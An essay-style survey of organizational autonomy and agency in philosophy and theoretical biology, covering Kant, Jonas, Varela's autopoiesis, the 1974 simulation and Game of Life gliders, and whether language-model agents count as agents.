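# Self-maintaining organization as a condition of genuine agency

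## What it means to call a system autonomous in the biological sense

A system has organizational autonomy when its own activity produces and maintains the conditions that activity depends on. A living cell has this property because its chemical reactions build the enzymes and membrane that those reactions need to continue. One tradition in theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind holds that only a system with this property can have goals of its own, and so be an agent. That tradition counts a bacterium as an agent but not a self-driving car.

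Engineers use the word "autonomous" in a different sense. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention", and a December 2025 draft has the same wording. This definition concerns only whether a person has to intervene during the work. It does not specify who intends the tasks, which in practice is the buyer or the manufacturer.

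People who build agents from language models think of autonomy in a similar way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to act without the user, and grades it by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Autonomy in this sense is a design choice separate from capability, so a developer can give a very capable agent very little of it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recorded how long its coding agent Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

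All of this is engineering autonomy, the capacity to carry out a task without human intervention. The measurement does not depend on where the task came from or what keeps the agent in existence.

Some researchers in robotics and artificial life have found this usage too broad. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that it had deprived the field of an important concept. Smithers argued that biology, law and ethics all use "autonomous" for a system that makes its own laws, whereas the robots of the day only regulated themselves. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed the existing definitions and sorted them by whether they look at outward behaviour or at internal organization. The behavioural definitions were very easy to satisfy. One author applied the term to a remotely controlled Mars explorer and credited both humans and thermostats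 with a single overriding concern, what to do next. By the organizational definitions, current robots are "by constitution non-autonomous", because what a robot does has no bearing on how it came to exist or whether it continues to exist. Froese and colleagues took the quoted phrase from a 1974 paper by Francisco Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe.

Froese and colleagues saw a problem with each sense of autonomy. The behavioural sense is so inclusive that it risks becoming meaningless, while the organizational sense is more precise but applies to hardly anything except organisms. They wanted to join the two in one framework. For the question of agency, it is enough that a system can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A bacterium has organizational autonomy although nobody has set it a task, and a warehouse robot may work unattended for weeks without contributing anything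 to its own upkeep. So a longer unattended run is not evidence of organizational autonomy.

The moral and political idea of autonomy is separate from the biological one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as a person's capacity to live by reasons and motives that are their own.

### A short chronology

Immanuel Kant discussed organisms as self-organizing beings in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Scientific treatment began with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby contributed *Design for a Brain* to this field in 1952. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen published his first abstract models of the cell in 1958, and the philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966. In 1972, the Chilean biologists Maturana and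 Varela proposed the concept of autopoiesis, a network of processes that makes its own components and the boundary around them. Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* followed in 1979.

Two schools grew from this work. The enactive approach, which Varela and colleagues launched in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), explains mind as arising from the self-maintaining activity of embodied systems. The organizational approach developed around Alvaro Moreno at the University of the Basque Country and deals more with life and biological function. Its key works include Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), a paper on what it means for an organ to have a function, and Moreno and Matteo Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy* (2015).

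*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) describes an agent as a self-maintaining system that regulates its interactions with its surroundings by its own norms. *Sensorimotor Life* (Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran, 2017) extends this approach to habits. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the 2009 criteria to language models, and *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) returns to the underlying physics.

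### The central argument

The case against artificial agents runs through several of these works, and it comes down to four steps:

1. An agent acts by norms of its own, that is, by standards of success and failure that do not come from a designer or an observer.
2. Norms are a system's own only if something is at stake for that system in meeting them.
3. Something is at stake for a system only if it must keep producing itself in order to exist.
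4. Current AI systems do not keep producing themselves.

It follows that current AI systems are not agents, however much engineering autonomy they have.

Ordinary usage supports step 1. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in a person's own body, yet nobody counts them as actions. Barandiaran and colleagues say this is because the movements serve no goal or norm. Anything subject to a norm can fail to meet it. An animal reaching for food can miss, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The norm must also be the agent's own. An observer can judge a machine by some criterion (the clock is slow, the robot missed a corner), but that judgment reflects what the observer wants from the machine.

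Steps 2 and 3 rest on an idea that Barandiaran and colleagues take from Jonas. Unlike a stone, which persists by inertia, an organism persists only as long as it keeps doing certain things. The tradition calls this condition precariousness, meaning that the processes that make up the organism would run down if the network sustaining them stopped. For the organism, there is therefore a difference between what it is doing and what it ought to be doing, and this difference doesn't depend on an observer.

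For step 4, *Transforming Agency* points out that people build and maintain language models. Training adjusts the models using a loss function, a numerical measure of error that engineers choose, and nothing in a model starts to decay when it gives a bad answer.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a step. Steps 2 and 3 are the most open to dispute. It is far from obvious that things can matter to a system only through its continued existence, since people care a great deal about chess games and crosswords. Members of the tradition also disagree about what "producing itself" means. Some take it to mean metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because a network of habits or of brain activity might also sustain itself and have something to lose. On that reading, step 3 requires self-maintenance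 of some kind, but not necessarily a chemical kind. Unlike the other steps, step 4 is a claim about existing machines, which engineers could in principle make false. Later sections test each step.

### Five cases

Five examples, which recur throughout, give the steps something to work on.

- The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporizes the wax that the flame burns, and sets up the draught that brings in oxygen. The flame therefore helps to keep itself going, but it has no way of finding more wax when the candle runs low.
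- A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets too cold and off again when the room is warm. Somebody else chose the temperature, and the thermostat lasts as well in a cold room as in a warm one.
- A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar and uses the sugar to power and rebuild its own parts, including its membrane and its swimming gear. If it goes without food for long enough, its chemistry runs down and in the end there is no bacterium.
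- A household robot cleans the floor and drives back to its charger when the battery is low. This looks like feeding, but a robot with a flat battery is still a complete robot, and any new parts come from a factory.
- A language model run as an agent receives a goal from a user and then repeats a cycle of choosing a step, carrying it out with software tools and taking in the result. Its numerical parameters stay fixed while it works, and other people look after the computers.

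The bacterium is the standard positive case in this literature. Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, also begins with a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient, as an example of a physical system that can act on its own behalf. But Kauffman's tentative definition differs in requiring self-reproduction and at least one thermodynamic work cycle, a repeatable process that turns a flow of energy into useful work. Self-reproduction means making another system of the same kind. Organizational autonomy concerns a system that keeps making itself, as a sterile mule does even though it cannot reproduce.

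The household robot is the hardest of the five to classify by intuition. Unlike the flame, it monitors an internal quantity and acts before that quantity runs out. According to the tradition, the robot still lacks something, but the lack is visible only in the physics of how it persists.

### Open systems and structures that need a flow

Things last in one of two ways. Barandiaran begins from this distinction, which goes back to the chemist Ilya Prigogine and colleagues.

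Rocks, crystals and planetary systems are conservative structures. Chemical bonds or gravity hold their parts together, and once formed they last without a supply of energy until something strong enough breaks them up.

Whirlpools and hurricanes are dissipative structures, which exist only while energy passes through them. The textbook example is the Bénard cell, which forms in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. When the heating is gentle, heat moves upwards by conduction, from molecule to molecule, and the liquid as a whole stays still. Above a certain temperature difference between bottom and top, small random movements grow instead of dying away, and the liquid organizes itself into rolling cells in which warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks. These cells carry heat upwards faster than conduction did, and they vanish when the heating stops. Nobody imposes the pattern, but once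 it exists it steers the molecules whose movement makes it up, and so helps to maintain itself.

This can look like a breach of the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder, or entropy, never decreases in an isolated system. Bénard cells are open systems, though, meaning that they exchange energy (and in other cases matter too) with their surroundings. The entropy of an open system changes in two ways:

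dS = dₑS + dᵢS

Here dᵢS is the entropy produced inside the system, which is never negative, and dₑS is the entropy that crosses the boundary, which can be positive or negative. A system can keep its order steady, with dS = 0, as long as it exports entropy as fast as it produces it. That takes a continuous flow from a source to a sink, such as from a hot plate to cool air or from food to waste. Physicists say a system maintained this way is far from equilibrium, the featureless state it would settle into if the flow stopped.

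The flame and the bacterium are far-from-equilibrium systems, which disappear without a flow of energy and matter. The thermostat and the robot are conservative structures, which need energy to operate but not to exist, so either can go without power for a year and remain intact. Barandiaran accepts that robots channel energy to change their surroundings, but sets them aside as a starting point for a theory of agency because they depend on other agents for their design and continued existence.

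A language model's parameters are a file that can be stored on a disk. The running computation exists only while current flows, and in that respect it resembles a flame. It differs in the respect that matters to the tradition, because a flame's heat draws in more fuel, whereas the text a model produces does nothing to keep the processor powered. *Transforming Agency* describes the hardware as indifferent to what kind of processing occurs, and even to whether any occurs.

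Energy flow alone does not make a system an agent either, or hurricanes would be agents. When the weather changes, a tornado disappears, and as Barandiaran observes, it can do nothing to survive. A Bénard cell has only one pattern, to which all its molecules contribute in the same way. In a network of chemical reactions, however, different kinds of molecules can do different jobs. Molecules are small conservative structures with particular shapes, and a molecule's shape determines which reactions it speeds up. A molecule that speeds up the reactions that produce it will become more common. A bacterium is a far-from-equilibrium system made of such specialized parts, which it has to keep producing.

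## Kant on organisms as natural purposes, and the step from self-production to self-legislation

The biological use of the word "autonomy" combines the idea that an organism makes itself with the idea that an autonomous being lives by a law it has given itself. Immanuel Kant gave both ideas their classic form, but in different books. The first appears in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, covers aesthetics and then teleology, the appeal to ends or goals in understanding nature. The second belongs to his ethics. Kant never derived either idea from the other, though Smithers assumes they go together when he complains that robots regulate themselves without making their own laws.

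### A tree and a watch

Kant is looking for objects whose own make-up forces us to think of ends, so he first sets mere usefulness aside. Sandy soil suits pine trees, but that is no reason to think the sea once left sand on the northern plains for the sake of the pines.

In Kant's vocabulary, an end or purpose is an effect that comes about because somebody represented it beforehand. Artefacts are the familiar case. A traveller who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country will conclude that somebody with the concept of a hexagon drew it, rather than wind or animals. Similarly, a house brings in rent, and the thought of that rent led the owner to build the house. The idea of the rent came before the house, so the cause still precedes its effect.

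An organism also looks like the product of a plan, yet it is a product of nature. Kant calls such a thing a natural purpose and provisionally describes it as "cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which maintains its species by producing other trees. The tree also produces itself as an individual, since it grows by converting what it takes in into material of its own kind, not just by adding matter. Finally, its parts maintain each other. The tree produces its leaves, but it will die if it loses them repeatedly. Most later accounts of organizational autonomy leave out reproduction and keep growth and the mutual maintenance of parts.

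Kant then replaces the provisional formula with two conditions:

1. The parts, in their existence and their form, are possible only through their relation to the whole.
2. The parts produce one another, and so produce the whole by their own activity, without a maker's concept to direct them.

A watch meets condition 1, because nobody would make a balance wheel except as part of a mechanism like this. It fails condition 2 because, although its wheels move one another and each is there for the sake of the rest, no wheel makes another. Nor does a watch replace a missing part, repair itself or turn raw metal into more watches. Kant says that a machine has only moving power, whereas an organism has formative power. By this test, the household robot that drives to its charger also has only moving power.

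Kant derives a rule for studying organisms from the two conditions. Investigators should treat every part as both an end and a means, and assume that nothing in the organism is in vain. He observed that anatomists already worked this way whenever they asked what a newly found structure was for.

### Why Kant stopped short of calling purposes a fact

Kant denied that this account was a theory of what organisms are. In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77, he distinguishes the claim that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced certain things in nature from the claim that human minds can make sense of those things only by thinking of such a cause. He makes only the second claim. The first is about the object and needs proof from the object.

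For Kant, the concept of a natural purpose is regulative, meaning that it guides inquiry, and not constitutive, meaning that it determines what an object is. An anatomist, for example, can look for the spleen's function without taking a view on whether anyone designed it. Kant ties this to the distinction between determining judgment, in which we apply a rule we already have to a case, and reflecting judgment, in which we have a case and look for the rule. Talk of purposes in biology belongs to reflecting judgment.

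One motive for the restriction was a dilemma that Moss and Newman describe. If purposes in nature are real, it seems that either mind is present in all matter or a designer outside nature intended what living things do. Kant thought the first option contradicted the notion of matter and the second would turn organisms into artefacts.

Kant also argues from the limits of human understanding. We understand a material whole as the effect of its parts. When the parts seem to depend on the whole, we can only understand this on the model of a plan, in which an idea of the whole guides the making of the parts. Kant asks us to imagine an intellect that grasps wholes directly and might see how an organism arises from mechanism without needing a plan. He does not claim that such an intellect exists. He needs only that we can conceive of one without contradiction, since our need to explain organisms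 by purposes may then come from our own understanding. In this context, Kant remarks that there will never be a Newton who explains a blade of grass by laws that no intention has arranged. The remark concerns what humans can explain and leaves open whether grass in fact arises from mechanism alone.

In *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, Kant praises the search for mechanical explanations and considers the idea that all animals descend from a common ancestor, which he found daring but not absurd. He thought the ancestor would have to be organized already, because he agreed with the naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach that lifeless matter could not have assembled itself into living things. Later science has challenged Kant most directly on that point.

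### Self-made and self-governed

In Kant's ethics, as set out in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), autonomy is the property a will has of being a law to itself. Kant says that everything in nature happens according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A stone falls without any idea of gravity. Someone who keeps a promise that is hard to keep, because promises bind everyone, acts on a rule that she recognizes as a rule. She gives herself that law in the sense that its authority comes from her own reason rather than from a command or from something she happens to want. When the rule comes from a desire, Kant calls this heteronomy, or law from elsewhere.

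The tree and the will are alike in that each contains something that might have come from outside, a maker in the tree's case and a lawgiver in the will's. But the leaves and trunk of a tree are related by production, which goes on whether or not anything represents it, whereas a will is related to its law by recognizing it.

The bacterium from the five cases shows the difference. Its organization makes sugar good for it and a poison bad for it, regardless of what any observer thinks. In that sense the standard is the bacterium's own, but having such a standard falls far short of legislating one. Similarly, a person's immune system may make peanuts very bad for her without her having adopted any rule against eating them.

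To be a lawgiver, a bacterium would first have to represent the standard that its build already tends to meet. It would then have to be able to compare what it is doing with that standard and treat a mismatch as a mistake. Endorsing the standard requires still more, because whoever endorses a rule must be able to consider rejecting it. A hunger striker's body makes food good for her, but she holds to a rule that tells her not to eat. A bacterium has a counterpart to her body but nothing like her commitment to a rule. Kantian autonomy also requires that she could will the rule for everybody.

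Kant writes that the human being is the only being on earth that forms a concept of ends for itself and can arrange ends into a system. For Kant, an oak is a natural purpose, but it does not set itself purposes. A person who eats only because she wants to stay alive is following an inclination, so self-preservation for its own sake is a poor model of Kantian autonomy. Kant's theory of organisms does include some self-legislation, but by the biologist, whose reflecting judgment gives itself a rule for investigating nature.

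The four-step argument for organizational autonomy survives this difficulty, but its conclusion is weaker than the word "autonomy" suggests. The argument requires norms that do not come from a designer or an observer, and a norm can meet that requirement without anyone having legislated it. Self-production might give a system needs of its own, but it does not make the system self-governing. Kant's definition of self-government does not mention self-production, and he held that the moral law applies to every rational being, whatever its body is like.

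### Jonas and the organism's interest in itself

Later authors who build on Kant's account of organisms mostly drop the restriction and take purposes to be real features of living things. Jonas did so in wartime letters to his wife, *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944* (Jonas 1944), which start from what makes a thing the same thing over time. A particle stays the same because an unbroken path through space and time connects its earlier and later positions, and it does nothing to bring this about. An organism keeps replacing its matter, so its sameness has to lie in its form, which it must go on producing. Jonas calls this identity "its own incessant production". He saw the organism's independence from any particular batch of matter as the first trace of freedom in nature.

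An organism with that freedom must also keep finding new matter or die. Jonas concludes that it has a concern for its own continuation, and that even a single-celled creature touching a foreign body encounters it as something that bears on this concern.

Exchange of matter can't by itself establish that something has concern. A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter streams through it, and few people think flames have any. Jonas also appeals to our own case. We are living bodies who know from the inside what it is to want to go on, and he held that only a living being can recognize life in others.

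Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected in 2016 that Jonas's attribution of purpose to organisms is anthropomorphic and conflicts with science. In *Projection or encounter?*, Hverven and Netland (2021) reconstruct a reply from Jonas's wider writings. Jonas argued that modern science excludes final causes as a rule of method, so it never discovered that there are none. Anyone who argues that purposes are unreal also has a purpose, which is to convince an audience. And since humans evolved from other organisms, it would be odd if purpose had appeared only with us. On this account, metabolism identifies which beings might act with purpose, and actual encounters with them support the judgment that they do.

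These points differ in strength. The point about method removes an objection but doesn't show that purposes exist. Hverven and Netland accept that the charge of self-contradiction establishes purposes only in human beings. Extending the argument from people to bacteria therefore depends on evolutionary continuity, but new capacities can appear in the course of evolution. Humans can do algebra, for example, and nobody infers from common descent that bacteria can do a little of it too. Hverven and Netland also criticize Jonas for judging the inner life of other organisms too much by their resemblance to humans.

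In the 1944 letters, Jonas also argues, more boldly, that matter could not have produced perceiving and thinking beings blindly, so the goal of producing them must have been in matter from the start. This comes close to the first half of the dilemma that Kant wanted to escape. It also neglects natural selection, which can build complex capacities without aiming at them.

### Weber and Varela: purpose known from inside

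In *Life after Kant* (2002), Varela and Andreas Weber, a biologist and philosopher, tried to give Jonas's picture a scientific basis. They argue that Kant described organisms correctly but that his restriction is out of date, because he could only speculate about self-organization, which chemists and physicists have since studied. Weber and Varela treat an autopoietic network as the empirical version of a natural purpose.

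Weber and Varela find two kinds of purpose in a self-maintaining system. It maintains its own identity, and because it does so, things around it acquire a value. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to carry on living. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish an organism's environment, which is the physical influences on it, from its world, which is those influences as they bear on its survival.

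This was a change of position for Varela. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, point out that Maturana and Varela's early work explicitly described autopoietic systems as having no goals. The chemistry in the theory was much the same in 2002, but the role of Jonas had changed, and with it the role of lived experience. Weber and Varela acknowledge that a biochemist can describe the loop between metabolism and membrane entirely from outside. They think we can see the purpose because we are living things and have an intuitive access to life that Kant denied we have.

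A Kantian need not accept that. Kant denied that humans have insight into how the parts of an organism depend on the whole, and feeling hungry doesn't give us that insight, even about our own bodies. Weber and Varela also move very quickly from self-production to subjectivity. They write that an individual that produces itself is by that very fact a locus of sensation and agency. The sucrose example supports the modest claim that some things are good for a bacterium, but it is not evidence that the bacterium senses anything in the way a subject does.

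### Mossio and Bich: self-determination as self-constraint

Mossio and Bich drop the appeal to inner experience and try to find purpose in the causal structure of organisms. A heart's contractions move the blood, circulation helps to keep the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. They identify the organism's goal with the conditions of existence that its own activity helps to secure. A knife's goal comes from the people who make and use knives, and that goal is not the knife's continued existence.

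Mossio and Bich reject two other ways of justifying teleology. Cybernetics defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism holds some variable. The definition is the same whether an engineer chose the range or the organism's survival depends on it, so it treats a thermostat and a warm-blooded body alike. The more popular alternative appeals to natural selection and holds that hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier hearts to spread. Mossio and Bich reply that this explanation applies to a lineage and presupposes individual organisms that already keep themselves alive.

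The water cycle is an awkward case for Mossio and Bich's proposal. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds that bring the rain, so every stage helps maintain the others. The philosopher Georg Toepfer accepts that such a cycle is teleological. Mossio and Bich disagree because the things that direct the water, above all the slope of the land, are not products of the cycle. A river does cut into its bed, but the cycle would continue if it did not. In an organism, the structures that direct the flow of matter and energy, such as enzymes and membranes, depend on one another for their upkeep. Mossio and Bich call these structures constraints and their mutual dependence closure. On this view, an organism determines itself in the sense that it maintains the constraints under which it works.

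An ecosystem might have closure, and the view's proponents accept the surprising consequence that it would then have purposes. They leave open whether simpler dissipative structures, such as the candle flame, constrain themselves.

"Self-constraint" and "self-legislation" sound similar but differ in how the constraint works. A membrane constrains molecules by physically letting some through and stopping others, whereas a law constrains a person through her recognition of it, which is why she can break it. Mossio and Bich also speak of norms, because an organism must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. But this means only that the organism will cease to exist if it behaves otherwise. A further argument is needed to show that behaving in those ways is a standard the organism ought to meet.

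### Replies from Kant's side

Many Kant scholars and some philosophers of biology still keep the restriction. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent defence of the organizational approach, counts Angela Breitenbach and Philippe Huneman among those who treat purposes as a guide for research. It also reports a difficulty that Hannah Ginsborg raises for that position. She argues that nobody can regard a thing as if it were designed without regarding it as in fact designed. If she is right, Kant's "as if" commits us to more than it seems to.

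Other scholars doubt that more science would settle the matter. Huneman compares a normal chick with a malformed one that cannot survive. The laws of physics explain both equally well, so they cannot be the basis for judging that one of them went wrong. For Kant, that judgment comes from our idea of the whole animal. Thomas Teufel holds that, on Kant's view, mechanism is enough to explain the bodily reality of organisms, while our awareness of them as designed requires teleology. If Teufel is right, discoveries about self-organization leave the restriction in place.

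*With Kant, Beyond Kant* answers that Kant's idea of causes was too narrow and his idea of wholes too artificial. It follows Robert Rosen in holding that one item can play several causal roles. If an enzyme helps to produce a membrane, and the membrane helps to maintain the enzyme, then the membrane is also what the enzyme is for. Kant thought that parts could depend on a whole only through an idea of that whole. The organizational approach replaces the idea with the actual network, so that a part depends on the whole by depending on the other parts and their interactions. In Huneman's terms, Kant required both design (parts that fit a whole) and epigenesis (parts that produce one another), and the organizational approach keeps only epigenesis.

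Mossio and Bich's account is the best available answer to Kant, but it changes what counts as a purpose. For Kant, an end was an effect that comes about through a representation of it. Mossio and Bich describe causes that run forward in time and need no representation. Kant could accept every detail of their account and call it an unexpectedly good mechanical explanation. They have a strong case that organisms differ physically from watches and water cycles. Whether to call that difference "purpose" depends on whether a purpose has to be somebody's idea. By deciding that it does not, they give up representation, the one element that purposes and self-given laws had in common for Kant.

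Giving up Kant's idea of the whole creates problems in biology too. A tadpole breaks down its own gills and tail, which is strange if its goal is to maintain its present organization. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* replies that the goal changes along with the animal. An unbroken causal process must link one organization to the next, but no particular set of organs has to survive. But if the goal is always whatever keeps the current organization going, it is hard to say what is wrong with a malformed animal that stays alive. Kant's idea supplied a standard for that case. The paper grants that the place of design in the organizational approach is still problematic.

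Its answer relies on regulation, which is also the closest an organism comes to having a rule. Some mechanisms in a cell are separate from basic metabolism and respond to a change, such as a different food supply, by switching other parts to a different way of working. On this account, the regulating mechanisms set conditions that the other parts then achieve, so a standard is no longer the same thing as the activity that meets it. This gives the bacterium part of what it lacked in the comparison with a lawgiver. But the mechanism cannot consider whether it has switched on the right regime, and when it misfires, the bacterium has malfunctioned without breaking any law it had accepted.

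## Autopoiesis: networks that produce their own parts and boundary

Maturana and Varela first proposed the autopoietic network to explain what makes a thing alive. Weber and Varela later presented it as the scientific version of Kant's natural purpose.

Life is usually defined by a list. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer distinguishes lists of material ingredients from lists of typical traits, such as metabolism, growth and self-replication. Both kinds can misclassify things. A cell that died a minute ago still has nearly all its ingredients, and a list that requires self-replication excludes sterile mules, which are alive.

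Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, looked instead for a form of organization that all living things share. They call a system autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing", if it is a network of processes that produce components, and if those components do two things:

1. Through their interactions, they keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the network a distinct unit in the space in which they exist.

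In a cell, the processes are chemical reactions and the components are molecules. In Maturana and Varela's 1973 wording, which Bich and Arnellos (2012) quote in full in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, "production" also covers transforming and destroying components, as when a cell takes an old protein apart and reuses the pieces. Clause 1 holds because many of the molecules are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make more molecules, including more enzymes. Clause 2 holds because some of the reactions make the lipids of the membrane. The membrane keeps the other molecules close enough together to go on reacting, so the network depends on the boundary it produces.

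Most machines are allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves, as a car factory produces cars. Varela, Maturana and Uribe give the example of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A ribosome contains proteins that ribosomes made, but other processes in the cell put it together. A thing can therefore be an indispensable part of an autopoietic system without being autopoietic itself.

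McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, roughly summarizes autopoiesis as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". A set of molecules is collectively autocatalytic if its members speed up one another's production. Such a set could thrive in a glass flask, but its reactions would not produce the flask that holds it together, whereas an autopoietic system must produce its own boundary.

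### What stays and what changes

Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that make it a system of its kind, and the structure is the actual parts and how they happen to be related. A cell's structure changes with every molecule it replaces, but its organization lasts until the circle of production breaks and the cell disintegrates.

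The relations that define an autopoietic system hold between processes, so a spatial arrangement of parts is not enough to make one. Varela, Maturana and Uribe point out that if all its processes stopped at one instant, with every part in place, the result would be a kind of crystal.

The distinction also allows different materials to have the same organization. Maturana and Varela once called the nature of the components "irrelevant", which Bich and Arnellos take to apply only to properties that play no part in the network. Components still have to be able to form, transform one another and break down, so billiard balls could not take the place of molecules.

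Von Kamp (2002), in *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, objects that Maturana and Varela never specify which relations make up the autopoietic organization. Bacteria and animal cells differ a great deal, and it is unclear whether they share one organization or have two that both qualify as autopoietic. Until somebody settles that, the claim that an organism's organization stays the same while its structure changes is hard to test. For instance, we cannot use the definition to determine whether a tadpole's organization persists in the frog.

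### The 1974 computer model

Varela, Maturana and Uribe wrote a computer simulation to show autopoiesis in something simpler than a cell. Each position on its rectangular grid holds a substrate particle (S), a catalyst (K), a link (L) or nothing. The simulation starts with one or a few catalysts, and substrate fills the rest of the grid.

In each time step, particles move at random to neighbouring positions. Catalysts and links push substrate out of their way. Three rules then change what is on the grid:

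1. **Production: K + 2S → K + L.** If two substrate particles lie next to a catalyst and next to each other, the catalyst can turn them into one link. The link takes up one position and leaves a hole in the other. Each catalyst makes at most one link per step.
2. **Bonding: L + L → L–L.** Neighbouring links join into chains. A link can have no more than two bonds, and they cannot meet at an angle of less than 90 degrees, so chains do not branch but can close into a ring. Bonded links stop moving.
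3. **Decay: L → 2S.** For every link, bonded or free, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below a preset value, the link breaks down into substrate.

Substrate can pass through a chain of bonded links, but catalysts and free links cannot. If a chain closes around a catalyst, substrate continues to enter and the catalyst continues to turn it into links, which build up inside. Eventually a link in the ring decays, and a free link drifts into the gap, bonds with its neighbors and closes the ring again. The catalyst thus produces the links that repair the ring, which in turn keeps the catalyst and free links together.

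This works only within narrow limits. A ring needs about ten links to enclose any space, and Varela, Maturana and Uribe found that rings were viable only if the chance of decay was below about 0.01 per link per step. At that rate, a ring of ten loses a link every ten steps on average, and a ring of forty loses one every two or three. Repairs depend on a loose link wandering to the right place by chance, so decay limits how large a ring can be.

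Nothing on the model's grid makes catalysts. Varela, Maturana and Uribe's six-question test for autopoiesis allows this, because it accepts a component that the network does not produce if that component is permanent and necessary for producing the others. Von Kamp objects that this exemption contradicts the circularity at the core of the definition. The objection is a good one, since real cells make their own enzymes, whereas the programmer put the catalyst on the grid. The model convincingly demonstrates a network that makes and repairs its own boundary, but not one that makes all its parts.

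### The missing rule

In the 1990s Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, set out to program the model again. McMullin (1997) found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and the published results. Varela provided some unpublished FORTRAN IV source code for an early version, which contained an interaction missing from all earlier descriptions of the model.

McMullin and Varela (1997) report that a rule they call chain-based bond inhibition is critical. It prevents free links from bonding when they are next to a link that already has two bonds, as every link in an intact ring does. Von Kamp explains that without the rule, the free links inside the ring tend to bond with one another. Bonded links cannot move, so there are soon no free links left to drift into a gap. With the rule, McMullin and Varela's new version produced rings that formed spontaneously and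 persisted.

The rule was in the old code, so the fault lay in the documentation. For 23 years, the published description of the theory's standard illustrationَ omitted a rule that the result depended on. The discovery also makes the model a little less impressive, because a self-repairing unit needs a fourth rule, which keeps a stock of spare parts loose, in addition to the three very simple rules that had seemed sufficient. But the fourth rule is as local as the others, since it refers only to a link's immediate neighbours and never to the ring as a whole.

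### The glider

Beer chose a simpler object for a more exact analysis. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. An off-cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on-cell stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five on-cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The cells stay where they are, and the rules turn them on at the glider's front and off at its back. The glider's structure therefore changes completely while its organization persists. Beer began to study gliders as model autopoietic systems in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

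In this analysis, a process is the rules turning one cell on or off, or keeping it on or off, in a single step. One process depends on another if it needs the cell state that the other produces. Beer counts the 17 off-cells that touch the five on-cells as part of the glider, because what happens in them helps determine whether there will be a glider at the next step. These off-cells are the glider's boundary, and they differ from the empty grid beyond them only in their place in the network.

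A glider therefore has 22 cells, and it can take 16 forms: two shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror images. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul map the whole network of 352 processes and 5,912 dependencies. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others but enable none. They belong to cells that the glider sheds as it moves, and Beer and colleagues treat them as waste, outside the closed part of the network.

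The same analysis yields the exact conditions under which a glider survives. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer divided the effects that surrounding cells can have on a glider into destructive and nondestructive perturbations. Some nondestructive perturbations change the glider's direction. Beer and colleagues later counted about 144 quadrillion arrangements of a glider and its nearby surroundings. The glider still exists one step later in about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 800. Gliders are usually less delicate than this fraction suggests, because in most of the arrangements about half the surrounding cells are on. On an empty grid, a glider persists forever. But when Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed a large number of self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life for *Resilient Life*, they also found that the ability to recover was rare.

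Gaul (2024), in *Autopoiesis in RealLife Euclidean automata*, remarks that the theory of autopoiesis has developed mostly in words, with little formal work on ideas such as process and structure. The glider shows that the definition can be made exact, at least for a toy. It also shows how many decisions that takes. Somebody has to decide that an off-cell is a component and that keeping it off is a process, and that a boundary need not hold anything in. Each decision is reasonable, but together they admit something with no metabolism at all. Anyone who thinks that a glider obviously produces nothing will conclude that the definition is too loose. (Whether a pattern in a computer could itself be autonomous is a further question.)

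### Operational closure

But the definition seems too strict for some of the systems that interested Varela most. In the nervous system, for example, neurons affect one another by firing, but firing does not produce neurons. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela therefore kept the circularity of autopoiesis but dropped the requirement that the network produce its own material parts. The resulting condition, operational closure, is that every process in the network depends on, and enables, at least one other process in it. Autopoiesis is then the case in which the processes produce the network's components.

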